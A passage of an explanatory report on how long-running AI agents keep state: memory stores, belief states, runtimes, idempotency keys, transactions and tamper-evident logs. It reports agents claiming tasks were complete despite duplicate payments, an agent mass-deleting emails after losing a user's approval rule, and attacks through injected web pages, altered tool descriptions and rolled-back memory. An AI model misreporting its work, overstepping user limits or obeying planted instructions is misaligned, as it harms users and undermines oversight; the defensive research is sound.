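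The service saves every change as a new version of the memory, keeps earlier versions unchanged, and records which session made the change. To roll back, a developer fetches an earlier version and writes its content back as a new one. Developers can also redact an old version, which removes the text but keeps the record of who changed it and when. If two agents might edit the same memory, an update can include a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text the agent read. If the stored text has changed since, the service rejects the update, and the agent must read the new text and try again.

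Anthropic may delete versions of a memory after 30 days, although it keeps recent versions of memories still in the store, so a company that wants a longer audit trail has to export the versions. The log identifies the session a note came from, but someone may still have to read the transcript to learn whether the note came from the user or from a web page. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the online retailer Rakuten credits memory with cutting first-pass errors by 97%, but the announcement doesn't describe how Rakuten measured this.

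### Extracted facts and dated facts

With plain files, the agent must decide how to arrange its notes and where to look for them. Other systems do more of this automatically. In Mem0's 2025 design, a language model read each new pair of messages, with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before them, and extracted individual facts. The software turned each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then fetched the ten stored memories closest to the new fact, and the model chose whether to add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory it contradicted, or do nothing.

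In April 2026 Mem0 dropped the update and delete steps. The model now extracts facts in a single call, and the software adds them without overwriting anything. According to the company, this roughly halves extraction time and lets the model focus on understanding the input. Because the store keeps growing, Mem0 relies more on search, which ranks memories by a combined score for meaning, keywords and the people or things they mention. In effect, Mem0 now decides which fact is current when it searches memories rather than when it saves them. It can no longer delete a fact by mistake, but it may have to resolve the same contradiction in every later search.

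Search by similarity also misses some connections. In an example from Lupascu and Lupascu, an agent learns that Alice manages the Berlin office and later that the office handles European compliance. When asked about European compliance, the agent may not retrieve the note about Alice. A knowledge graph stores people and things as nodes and the relations between them as edges, so software can follow the edges from compliance to the Berlin office to Alice.

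A graph can also record when each relation held. *Time and Space* (2026) distinguishes a memory's timestamp from the period during which a fact was true. Graphiti, a graph engine from the company Zep, stores four times for every relation: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system marked it as out of date. If new information contradicts an old relation, Graphiti marks the old one as ended but keeps it, according to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026). Mem0's 2025 paper also described a graph version that marked outdated relations as invalid instead of deleting them.

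### A delivery address in two designs

Suppose a user gives an agent the delivery address 12 Elm Street on day 1. On day 9 the user writes, "I moved to 40 Oak Road on day 6." On day 20 the user asks the agent to order more coffee.

In Mem0's current design, the store contains two separate records by day 20. One lists the delivery address as 12 Elm Street, and the other describes the user's move to 40 Oak Road. When the agent searches for "delivery address", the older record may rank first because it contains those words. If the search returns both records with their dates, the model can work out that the coffee should go to Oak Road. Mem0 allowed up to 200 results per search in its own benchmarks, and both records would probably appear under a limit that high. With a limit of one, the search could return only the older record, and the coffee could go to Elm Street.

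Under the 2025 design, the agent would have tried to update or delete the Elm Street record on day 9. That would make day 20 easier, but the agent could then have trouble saying where it had sent an earlier order.

Graphiti would ideally store the following:

| Delivery address | Became true | Stopped being true | Recorded | Marked out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Elm Street | Day 1 | Day 6 | Day 1 | Day 9 |
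| 40 Oak Road | Day 6 | – | Day 9 | – |

On day 20, the agent can look up the current address and get only Oak Road. If a parcel went to Elm Street on day 7, the extra dates also show that Oak Road was already the right address, but that the agent had no way to know this until day 9.

This works only if a language model detects on day 9 that the user's message ends the earlier relation. Otherwise, the graph will contain two current addresses. In the adversarial tests in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), Graphiti handled only 24% of cases with time qualifiers and 13% of cases that replaced a fact using different words, partly because it stores rewritten facts instead of the original text.

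*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) mentions two other systems: APEX-MEM, which keeps everything and resolves changes when someone asks a question, and MemStrata, which uses fixed rules to replace outdated facts.

### Keeping an estimate of the world

Even a well-dated store holds evidence from which the agent must work out what is true now and what to do next. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, instead have the agent maintain that conclusion and act from it. Their framework, PoS (short for "Progression of States"), replaces the history in the agent's prompt with a belief state that has four parts:

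- an estimate of the relevant parts of the world
- the goal
- "epistemic gaps", the things the agent still needs to find out
- "achievement gaps", the things it still needs to bring about

If the task is to put a clean mug in the microwave, the estimate might list the mug as dirty and the microwave as closed, with a source and a confidence score for each. Not knowing where the sink is would be an epistemic gap, and not yet having cleaned the mug would be an achievement gap.

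In decision theory, a belief state assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, given everything the agent has seen and done. An agent with an exact belief state could throw away its history without making worse decisions. PoS only approximates a belief state in text, and its confidence scores don't have to add up to 1, so its updates can omit or distort information.

At each step the agent chooses one gap to work on, takes an action and drafts a new belief state. A component called the Belief Sentinel then checks the draft for contradictions within itself (the microwave is both open and closed) or with what the agent observed. The agent considers any contradictions found and revises the draft before adopting it. The Sentinel runs on the same language model as the agent, so both may miss the same errors.

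An agent can have a consistent belief state and still get nowhere. Luo and colleagues call this "Belief Trapping", and PoS looks for it over the last eight steps. *P* is the share of the gaps open at the start of this period that stayed open throughout. *S* is the share of steps that brought no progress. *R* measures how often the relevant part of the world estimate nearly matches what it was one to four steps earlier. PoS combines them into a health score:

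*H* = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*)

It calculates this for each type of gap, takes the lower result, and treats the agent as trapped if *H* is 0.25 or less. If four achievement gaps all stay open, six of the eight steps bring no progress, and *R* is lower than *S*, then *H* is 1 − 1 × 0.75 = 0.25, and PoS intervenes. If the agent had closed one of the gaps, *H* would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.44, and the agent would carry on.

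Multiplying by *P* prevents PoS from treating an unfinished task as stuck while the agent is still making progress. Including *R* detects an agent that swings back and forth between two explanations. *S* alone would miss this because, on diagnostic tasks, a large enough change in confidence in either direction counts as progress.

PoS then identifies whether the agent's estimate has stopped changing, is cycling, or is changing in ways that don't help with the current gap, and adds instructions to match. In one test, an agent investigating a slow inventory service couldn't tell whether the delay came from the database or from the service's own processing, and more log searches didn't help. At step 22, PoS added an instruction to stop repeating the searches and look for evidence that would separate the two explanations. After three more unproductive actions, the agent found increased processor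 activity and submitted the correct diagnosis at step 27.

Luo and colleagues tested PoS on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), office-style work with software tools (LOCA-Bench), software failures (RCA-100) and medical cases (ClinDiag). These are the success rates in percent with Qwen3.7-Plus:

| Method | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7 | 43.6 | 24.3 | 38.9 |
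| Best of four other methods | 72.4 | 52.6 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| PoS | 88.8 | 56.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| PoS without consistency checks | 73.9 | 44.6 | 31.1 | 44.5 |
| PoS without trapping detection and recovery | 73.1 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 42.4 |

PoS also came first on all four benchmarks with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. With GLM-5.3, its lead over the best alternative was only 1.5 points on ALFWorld, where there was little room left to improve, but almost 9 points on RCA-100. The checks mattered most on LOCA-Bench. Without them, PoS scored within about 2 points of the full history with all three models, so writing down a belief state helped little there unless something checked it.

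The improvement requires many more tokens. On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as the full history. The agent itself used 21% fewer tokens, but maintaining and checking the belief state used far more than this saved. All methods had the same limits on actions but not on tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

A belief state also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In many of the wrong medical diagnoses, the agent had received the right information but failed to interpret it. Side constraints don't fit easily into the design either. Yue's rule about waiting for approval was neither a fact to find out nor an outcome to bring about, so PoS would preserve it reliably only if the agent treated it as part of the goal.

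## Third view: the surrounding software should hold the state

Memory files and belief states share a weakness: a model writes them, so one bad edit can change what the agent takes to be true. Supporters of a third view let the model propose changes but leave the official record to ordinary software. Software can add every event to a log without rewriting it, so a crash or a bad summary doesn't destroy the original. It can also refuse a forbidden action regardless of what the prompt contains. Under the proposal in *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the model suggests actions and "the runtime alone decides" which of them may affect the real world. (A runtime is the harness together with the services that run its tools and store its records.)

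Such a log would have preserved Yue's rule about waiting for approval, but the harness would still have had to put the rule back into the prompt or block the deletions itself.

### Progress files and version control

The simplest form of this approach needs only a few files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a harness for work that spans many context windows, inspired by how human engineers work. An "initializer" first turns a request, such as building a Slack clone, into a list of features, a progress file, a Git repository and a start-up script (AI Engineer, 2026). Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. A coding agent then builds one feature at a time and leaves its files for the next session, as Anthropic explains in a later post.

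That session starts with an empty context, but the files record, for example, that login works and file uploads don't. If the last session broke something, Git still holds the earlier code. Anthropic's team stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani estimates that a developer can build a basic agent of this kind in an evening. Osmani thinks most of what Google and Anthropic add in their products is recovery, security and monitoring at scale.

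But the model still edits the progress file and sets the flags. If it marks a broken feature as passing, the next session builds on that mistake.

### How Managed Agents recovers from a crash

In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a hosted service launched in April 2026, the harness writes the record, rather than the model. Anthropic first ran each session in a single container, an isolated environment that behaves like a small computer. If the container failed, the session was lost. A harness bug, a dropped network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. Engineers could hardly open the container to investigate, because it often held user data.

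Anthropic then split the agent into three parts: the session log, the harness, and a sandbox where Claude runs code and edits files. A few calls connect them:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| emitEvent | Adds an event to the session log |
| getEvents | Reads a chosen stretch of the log |
| getSession | Fetches the log for a session |
| wake | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| execute | Sends a tool its name and input, and returns text |
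| provision | Builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe |

Suppose Claude asks to run some tests. The harness calls execute, the sandbox runs the tests and returns their output, and the harness saves the output with emitEvent. If the sandbox fails partway through, the harness reports a tool-call error to Claude. If Claude decides to try again, provision supplies a new sandbox. If the harness fails, wake starts a new one, which fetches the log with getSession and continues from the last event without needing anything from the old harness.

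The log also makes compaction less risky because the harness can use getEvents to retrieve the original messages, such as those just before a particular action. The harness can also rearrange them before passing them to Claude. But someone still has to build a harness that fetches the right messages.

Some of the three parts are harder to replace than others. If the service lost the log, none of these calls could rebuild it. A standard recipe recreates only a sandbox's starting point, not the edits Claude has made since. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that the service stores the sandbox's state and checkpoints its container when a session goes idle. A container that fails during work could still lose recent edits.

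Security was another reason for the split. In the original design, code written by Claude ran in the same environment as the access tokens for outside services. An attacker who planted instructions in a web page only had to get Claude to read the tokens from its environment, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic could have issued tokens with narrower permissions, but that approach relies on Claude being unable to do much with a limited token, which may become less true as models improve.

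Managed Agents therefore keeps tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them. For Git, the service uses the token to set up the repository while it prepares the sandbox, so Claude can push and pull code without handling the token. For other tools, the tokens stay in an encrypted vault, and a proxy fetches them and makes the outside call for Claude. An attacker who hijacked Claude could still misuse the tools available in that session, but would find it much harder to steal the tokens.

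Sessions also start faster, because Claude can begin before a container is ready and some sessions never need one. Time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first piece of its response, fell by about 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile. Neither of Anthropic's posts gives a figure for how often runs recover from a crash or finish correctly.

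### The runtime from OpenAI and Amazon

The Stateful Runtime Environment that OpenAI and Amazon announced in February 2026 has a similar purpose. It is meant to carry an agent's history, tool state and permissions from step to step, but OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how a run would recover after a failure.

The resulting product, Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, entered a limited preview in April 2026 and is now in public preview. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026), each agent has its own identity, logs each action and runs in the customer's AWS environment. Agents run code on Amazon's AgentCore platform by default, according to AWS's product page.

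OpenAI has also released a version that it manages itself. *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) says the service, launched in September, uses the Codex harness and should keep agents running reliably for days. oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that AWS opened a preview of Anthropic's design in 14 regions on December 1, with the agent's tools and code running in the customer's own AWS account.

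### Durable execution: replaying a log

Durable execution, a general method for helping programs survive crashes, predates AI agents. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) briefly describes it. An engine records each step of a program. After a crash, the engine reruns the program and requires it to issue the same commands in the same order.

Suppose a program asks a model to pick an overdue invoice, downloads that invoice, and crashes before emailing a manager about it. On restart, the engine runs the program from the top, but takes the model's choice and the invoice from the log instead of repeating those steps. It then sends the email. Resuming from a checkpoint, such as one saved at the end of a stage, avoids replaying the steps before that checkpoint.

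Language models complicate replay because the same prompt can produce different answers. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) therefore records every model and tool response under a hash of the request. During replay, a request with a matching hash gets the recorded response. A strict mode also compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. This catches, for instance, code that behaves differently on each run because it reads the current time.

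If a developer changes the program between the crash and the restart, the engine can usually still replay the old history, provided the edit affects only later steps. An edit to earlier steps makes the replay fail unless the developer has marked the versions.

*L3M* (2026) describes an agent whose harness uses the log to compute everything the model reads. Resuming, rewinding and branching off a new run are then the same operation, applied to different stretches of the log. However, acting on the world and recording the result are still separate operations, and a crash can happen between them.

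### A payment just before a crash

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier $500. The harness writes "about to pay invoice 204" in the log, sends the request to a payment service, and writes "paid" when the answer arrives. If the harness crashes, it reads the log on restart and retries any payment that has no result:

| Moment of the crash | Last entry in the log | Without a key | With the same key |
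|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending the request | "About to pay" | Retry; one payment | Retry; one payment |
| After the payment, before recording it | "About to pay" | Retry; two payments | Retry; one payment |
| After recording the payment | "Paid" | No retry; one payment | No retry; one payment |

The log is identical in the first two cases, so the harness can't determine whether it has already paid. Never retrying would avoid double payments but might leave the supplier unpaid.

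An idempotency key is a label that makes a repeated request harmless. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key, such as "pay-invoice-204", and saves it in the log. It attaches the key to every attempt. When the payment service receives a key it has already processed, it returns the original result instead of paying again.

The agent could also ask the service whether the payment went through before trying again. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking is not always enough. The payment request may have been lost, or it may be delayed and still arrive. In both cases the agent gets a timeout and then finds no payment, so it can't tell which happened.

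Suppose the agent always completes a lost payment within *T* of the timeout, and the service's list of payments is out of date by up to *λ*. If the original request is stuck for longer than *T* + *λ*, the agent has the same evidence as if the request were lost, so it pays again, and then the original arrives as well. With *T* at five minutes and *λ* at two, a delay of eight minutes causes a double payment. Waiting longer solves this only if the agent knows the maximum delay.

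Li, who works at Microsoft, also tested nine models with six simulated services in 25,930 runs. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they created one in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did best at 25%, so a stronger model helps here. But when the network delivered a request twice, even the strongest models created duplicates in 74% of runs, because no error prompted them to check.

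When every service accepted keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When delays varied widely, harness code that waited up to an hour before checking acted exactly once only 84% of the time, compared with 94% when the harness attached keys automatically. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

These results support only part of the third view. Replacing one harness with another made almost no difference. Without keys, even code that had access to requests still in transit reached only 87% success across the tested faults. Success reached 99% when every service supported keys and the harness attached them. The surrounding software can therefore prevent most duplicates, but it needs the outside service to support keys.

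### Who should create the key

A model can supply the key itself, but it has to use the same one when it retries. In 490 retries of delayed requests, Li's agents changed the key only twice, although in 56 cases they had sent the first attempt without one.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found less reliable behavior when agents write code. One block of code might add a product to a cart, save an address and place an order. If the order fails, the first two steps have already taken effect, but the agent may rewrite and rerun the whole block. Trofimov and Novikov examined recorded runs in simulated apps, mostly a shopping app, and estimated that about 25% of recoveries after such partial failures did harm. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. A check for repeats would not catch the others, which emptied a cart the user had filled earlier or ordered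 the wrong product.

They then had the small model gpt-oss-20b finish 17 of these tasks and supply keys for its actions. The keys did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key after rewriting the code. The test was small and used a weak model, so it doesn't contradict Li's results, but it shows why a harness shouldn't rely on the model to supply the key.

The harness could instead compute a key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses this formula:

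*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content, time interval)

Including the time interval in the key lets an agent deliberately make the same payment again next month. But if the intervals are an hour long and the harness recomputes the key after a crash, a payment first sent at 9:59 gets a different key when it is retried at 10:01. The harness has to save the original key to avoid this.

Keys based on content are also imperfect. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that they would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, but would also have matched necessary actions in 30 runs, such as adding a product to the cart again after emptying it. A better key identifies the intended action, so two $500 payments for different invoices get different keys. The harness then has to recognize when a rewritten call serves the same intention, which is harder than comparing text.

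A harness that prevents duplicate actions must still determine after a crash whether an action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected faults into a runtime that kept a ledger of actions, used keys and checked the target system after a crash. In 200 crash and replay trials, it produced no repeated actions, while each of three simpler versions produced 117. With the check switched off, the runtime still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 relevant trials it couldn't establish whether the action had happened, so it couldn't have answered a customer asking about the $500.

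The full runtime was about a seventh as fast as the simplest version. It also required saved evidence before marking an action as finished, so faults in writing that evidence left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. The runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly blocks automatic retries when an action's outcome is unknown, until it has enough evidence.

### Transactions for agents

An idempotency key protects a single action, but some tasks need several actions to succeed together. Databases handle this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. An agent runtime can work similarly. The model proposes actions, software validates them, and the runtime commits those that pass. If the runtime later has to offset an action it can't reverse, it takes another action to compensate, such as issuing a refund.

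*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts a 1987 database method called a saga. Each action *T*ᵢ has a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If *T*ⱼ fails, the software runs *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁, undoing the earlier actions in reverse order. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel has no room, the software cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, and the agent replans the affected part of the trip.

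Compensation can't fully undo an action. The airline may keep a cancellation fee, and someone who receives a correction has still read the original email. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that if a record later turns out to be wrong, the agent can find everything it has to correct.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems in March 2025. In one, a traffic jam at 1:00 p.m. forced a change of plan, and DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1:05, although under the original schedule he had already arrived there at 12:40. A log of completed steps should prevent this mistake. However, the tests involved no real bookings or cancellations, only schedules, and they compared individual plans instead of measuring success rates over many runs.

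Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, try to avoid the need for compensation by delaying actions that can't be undone. Their prototype works in three phases:

1. **Prepare:** File changes go into a separate copy that the agent can read, and outgoing actions such as messages wait in an "outbox".
2. **Validate:** The runtime checks all the changes and waiting actions together, including which earlier results they depend on and whether the agent has permission.
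3. **Commit or abort:** If the checks pass, the runtime applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Suppose an agent reads server logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step looks normal by itself. Cordon tracks the message back through the summary to the logs, so it can stop the key from leaking even if the agent has rewritten the key in a form that a text filter would miss.

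Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, and an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all of them. Checks modelled on existing defenses stopped 14 in advance, while Cordon stopped all 45. On two sets of ordinary tasks, Cordon completed about as many as the unprotected agent. The risky workflows took about 23% longer when every action was approved, including the wait for approval. The team designed both the workflows and Cordon, so the perfect score shows that Cordon handles the risks it targets, not that it would catch everything in normal use. Cordon also can't control tools whose effects it can't observe.

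A runtime like this could have held Yue's deletions in the outbox and blocked them under a limit on mass deletion, even after her rule had disappeared from the summary. But some actions can't wait until the end of a task. An agent arranging travel may need a confirmed train before it can choose a hotel, so it has to book the train and risk having to cancel. A crash can also leave it unclear whether a released action went through. Cordon resends the action only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete, and otherwise flags it for audit or compensation.

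The State-Aware Runtime proposal is broader than either system, but it is a conceptual framework and research agenda with no tested implementation. In the proposal's third version, from August 2026, the model generates several possible actions, and a simulator or sandbox estimates their consequences. Evaluators rank the results, and the runtime commits one action, observes what happens and plans again. After a failure, the runtime has to restore both the saved data and the context and memories that the model will use to make its next proposal. Otherwise the model could repeat the mistake that led to the rollback.

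*StatePlane* (Annapureddy, Mulcahy and Thamatani, 2026) also offers a design without test results, although it proposes six benchmarks. The software rebuilds the model's context before each call and records the outcome afterwards. In the paper's example, a fund manager says to buy more Tesla shares only below $195 or after earnings beat expectations. In a later session, the manager asks whether to buy at $206, and the software puts the rule back into the context. This works only if the software has kept the rule. StatePlane saves events that score high enough for usefulness, surprise and novelty, and lets unused ones fade, so a rule with a low score could disappear, as it can from a model's summary.

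## Fourth view: the record of state must be provable

A durable log lets a run recover from a crash, but it is weak evidence if the wrong party can edit it. An agent with access to its own log could remove the entry for a mistaken deletion, and so could an intruder or the company that runs the agent. Supporters of a fourth view want records that outsiders can check without trusting any of these parties.

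The agent's own account is no substitute for a provable record, as Yue's exchange with her agent about her rule illustrates. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In their design, the harness writes every record and keeps it where the agent can't change it.

Other people may also need proof. In Schneier's example, a personal assistant negotiates a bank loan, and the bank would want evidence that the applicant's data are complete and accurate. In another scenario, one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, the task causes harm, and the companies disagree about who authorized it. Neither company has much reason to accept a log that the other could have edited.

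### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each hash covers a record and the hash before it. For records *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃:

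*h*₁ = H(*r*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *r*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *r*₃)

Suppose an email agent's log has three records, and someone changes "deleted" to "archived" in the second. (These hashes are invented, and much shorter than real ones.)

| Record | Original text | Stored hash | Text after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User: ask before deleting | 7a3f | Same | 7a3f |
| 2 | Agent: deleted 200 emails | c21e | Agent: archived 200 emails | 90d4 |
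| 3 | User: stop | 58b0 | Same | e6f7 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 90d4 for record 2, which doesn't match the stored c21e. An intruder could replace that hash, but then record 3 wouldn't match. If the intruder replaced both hashes, the whole chain would be valid again. The auditor could detect this only with a copy of the original final hash, 58b0, stored somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. Saving such a copy is called anchoring.

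Without an anchor, removing records from the end is even easier, since deleting record 3 leaves a valid chain of two records. The chain check in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) caught changed entries but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

A Merkle tree can prove that a record belongs to a log without revealing the other records. Software hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. With three records, it can pair the third hash with a copy of itself. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the log's owner supplies that record, the hash of record 1, and the combined hash of the second pair. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with a saved copy. If someone has altered record 2, the roots differ. For a log of 1,024 records, the proof needs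 only ten hashes besides the record.

### Agent Flight Recorder and AEGIS

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine chains, trees and anchoring. Their system records each action that the model proposed, which policy checks and human approvals applied, what ran and what changed. It chains these events and builds a Merkle tree for every batch of 100. It then hashes each tree's root *M*ₜ together with the previous batch's result:

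*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

A missing batch therefore leaves a visible gap. The system publishes the 32-byte *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, so the two companies in a dispute don't have to agree on whose server to trust.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. These are the shares of attacks that each version detected:

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain anchoring |
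|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the final event, because there is no later event to reveal them. A second version of the history can be internally consistent, so detecting it requires something to compare it with.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite a batch before its root became public. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough.

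*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines the record with a check before each action. The system intercepts tool calls, scans their arguments, holds high-risk calls for human approval, and adds each decision to a signed hash chain. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which shares two authors with *AEGIS*, reports that the system blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set. Shah and Kathrotia cite a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for AEGIS, far longer than Agent Flight Recorder's, because scanning content takes more time than hashing it.

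Such records are still uncommon. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found tamper-evident audit trails in 5% of the projects it surveyed and no audit trail in 40%. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a tool that keeps a hash-chained log of every tool call.

### Trusted hardware and ElephantAgent

Signatures and hashes don't prevent an attacker from restoring an old copy of an agent's memory. If the attacker also restores the old signatures, every check passes, because the copy is genuine. The agent can detect this "rollback attack" only by comparing its memory with a recent fingerprint that the attacker can't also roll back.

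*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps that fingerprint in a trusted execution environment, where the processor isolates a program so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read or change its live memory. The hardware can also prove to a distant computer which code it is running, a process called remote attestation. Intel's trusted execution environment, TDX, can protect an entire virtual machine.

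ElephantAgent protects the parts of the context that the agent treats as authoritative:

- the names, descriptions, input formats and permissions of its tools
- long-term instructions
- the transcript
- notes and other files that the user has enrolled

It leaves out ordinary workspace files, such as build output, because other programs rewrite them all the time. For each user query, a component called the Context Guard follows these steps:

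1. It encodes the protected state in a standard form and hashes it to produce a digest.
2. It asks a separate ledger for the latest approved digest. The request contains a new random number, so an attacker can't answer with an old reply.
3. If the digests match, the agent works from exactly the content that the guard checked. Otherwise the guard stops the query.
4. When the query is complete, the guard computes the next state without applying it, seals a note of the pending change, and sends the new digest to the ledger.
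5. Once the guard has a signed receipt from the ledger, it writes the change to the agent's files.

Committing the digest before finalizing the files makes crashes easier to resolve. On restart, the guard compares its sealed note with the ledger, then finishes the update if the ledger has the new digest and discards it if not. This doesn't cover external actions, so a payment made just before a crash could still happen twice without an idempotency key.

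The ledger runs as several copies, each on trusted hardware. It accepts an entry only if the entry's number is one higher than the last, so two versions of the history can't both continue. If most of the copies fail, the agent stops until someone repairs the ledger. Users can still edit protected files, but they have to approve the exact change.

In the threat model, the attacker can change anything outside the trusted hardware, restore or delete sealed files, control an external tool server, and crash the agent at any moment. The attacker can't break the hardware or the cryptography, and doesn't control the language model.

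Jin and colleagues added ElephantAgent to DeepSeek's agent harness and tested two attacks. In one, a tool provider changed an approved tool's description so that it asked for internal notes. In the other, the attacker restored old instructions that still approved an outside review service, although the company had since barred it from confidential work. The table gives the number of trials out of ten in which the agent leaked the targeted content:

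| System | Changed tool description | Restored old state |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 5 | 10 |
| MemLineage (signed memories) | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard (consistency checks on memories) | 10 | 7 |
| Tool Result Parsing (filters tool results) | 8 | 10 |
| ACE (checks where information flows) | 0 | 10 |
| MCP Tool Pinning (stored hashes of approved tools) | 0 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | 0 | 0 |

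Tool pinning stopped the changed description but not the rollback, because the rollback also restored tool pinning's old hashes. Jin and colleagues tried another 140 attacks on ElephantAgent itself, for example with a fake ledger or a crash during an update, and all failed. The comparison favors ElephantAgent somewhat, because the other defenses check what enters the context and don't try to check whether the state is current.

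On five coding tasks, all 50 runs succeeded and took 2–7% longer than with the original harness. But even the hardest task took less than a minute, so the overhead could differ for an agent that works for days. The prototype hashes the whole protected state each time. As that state grew from about 0.7 to 2.9 megabytes, the time per step outside the model rose from 45 to 97 milliseconds, compared with about 22 for the original harness. Jin and colleagues suggest hashing only what is new in the transcript.

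ElephantAgent also doesn't evaluate changes that arrive through normal work. When the agent read a package notice with a planted instruction, the guard committed the instruction as a valid part of the transcript in all ten trials. GPT-6 Astra, acting as an auditor, later used the preserved history to identify the step where the instruction entered every time, and ElephantAgent restored the state from before it. A compaction summary that left out Yue's rule would presumably also count as a valid update. The ledger could prove which summary the agent used, but someone would still have to notice that the rule was missing.

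### A record for every transfer

Agent Flight Recorder and AEGIS focus on tool calls, and neither records what compaction removes or how consolidation rewrites a memory. Shah and Kathrotia instead have the harness write a record whenever state moves from one place to another. They distinguish eight kinds of transfer:

| Transfer | What the harness records |
|---|---|
| Observation | The source and hash of each piece of text, labels for its trustworthiness and sensitivity, and the tool call that produced it |
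| Context assembly | Hashes of the rule files, tool descriptions and memories it loads; which rules a software control enforces |
| Compaction | Which identifiers and user constraints the summary keeps or drops; a link to the full transcript and its hash |
| Memory write | The source text, who wrote the memory, how much authority it has, and the result of any verification |
| Consolidation | The memories it merges, their authority, and any entries it replaces or revokes |
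| Action | The tool and its arguments, the information behind the call, the approval, and how many times the agent has used that approval |
| Rollback | Which copies of the files, transcript, memory and server cache it restores; which outside effects have already happened |
| Delegation | The task, information and permissions that a sub-agent receives, and the result it returns |

All eight records share a format. Each contains the time, step and session, the hash of the previous record, and who acted and with what authority. It also contains hashes of the inputs and outputs and the result of every check. An auditor can follow these hashes back from a forbidden action to the memory that prompted it, and then to the web page its text came from.

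Ordinary code can do most of the checks, such as whether a sub-agent has more permissions than the agent that delegated the task. Checking a summary is harder because it may express a user's constraint in different words. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness extract the user's constraints before any untrusted content enters the context. After compaction, a model checks whether each constraint is still in the summary, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if any are missing. If Yue's diagnosis is right, this check could have exposed the problem before her agent resumed work.

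They tested a prototype on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless and included approved privileged actions, compactions and clean rollbacks. The other 120 contained injected faults, 20 of each of these kinds:

- a hidden instruction with a forged source
- a constraint dropped during compaction
- a consolidated memory with more authority than its source
- an old approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left old state on the inference server
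- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or misused untrusted content

| Type of record | Faults found | False alarms | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
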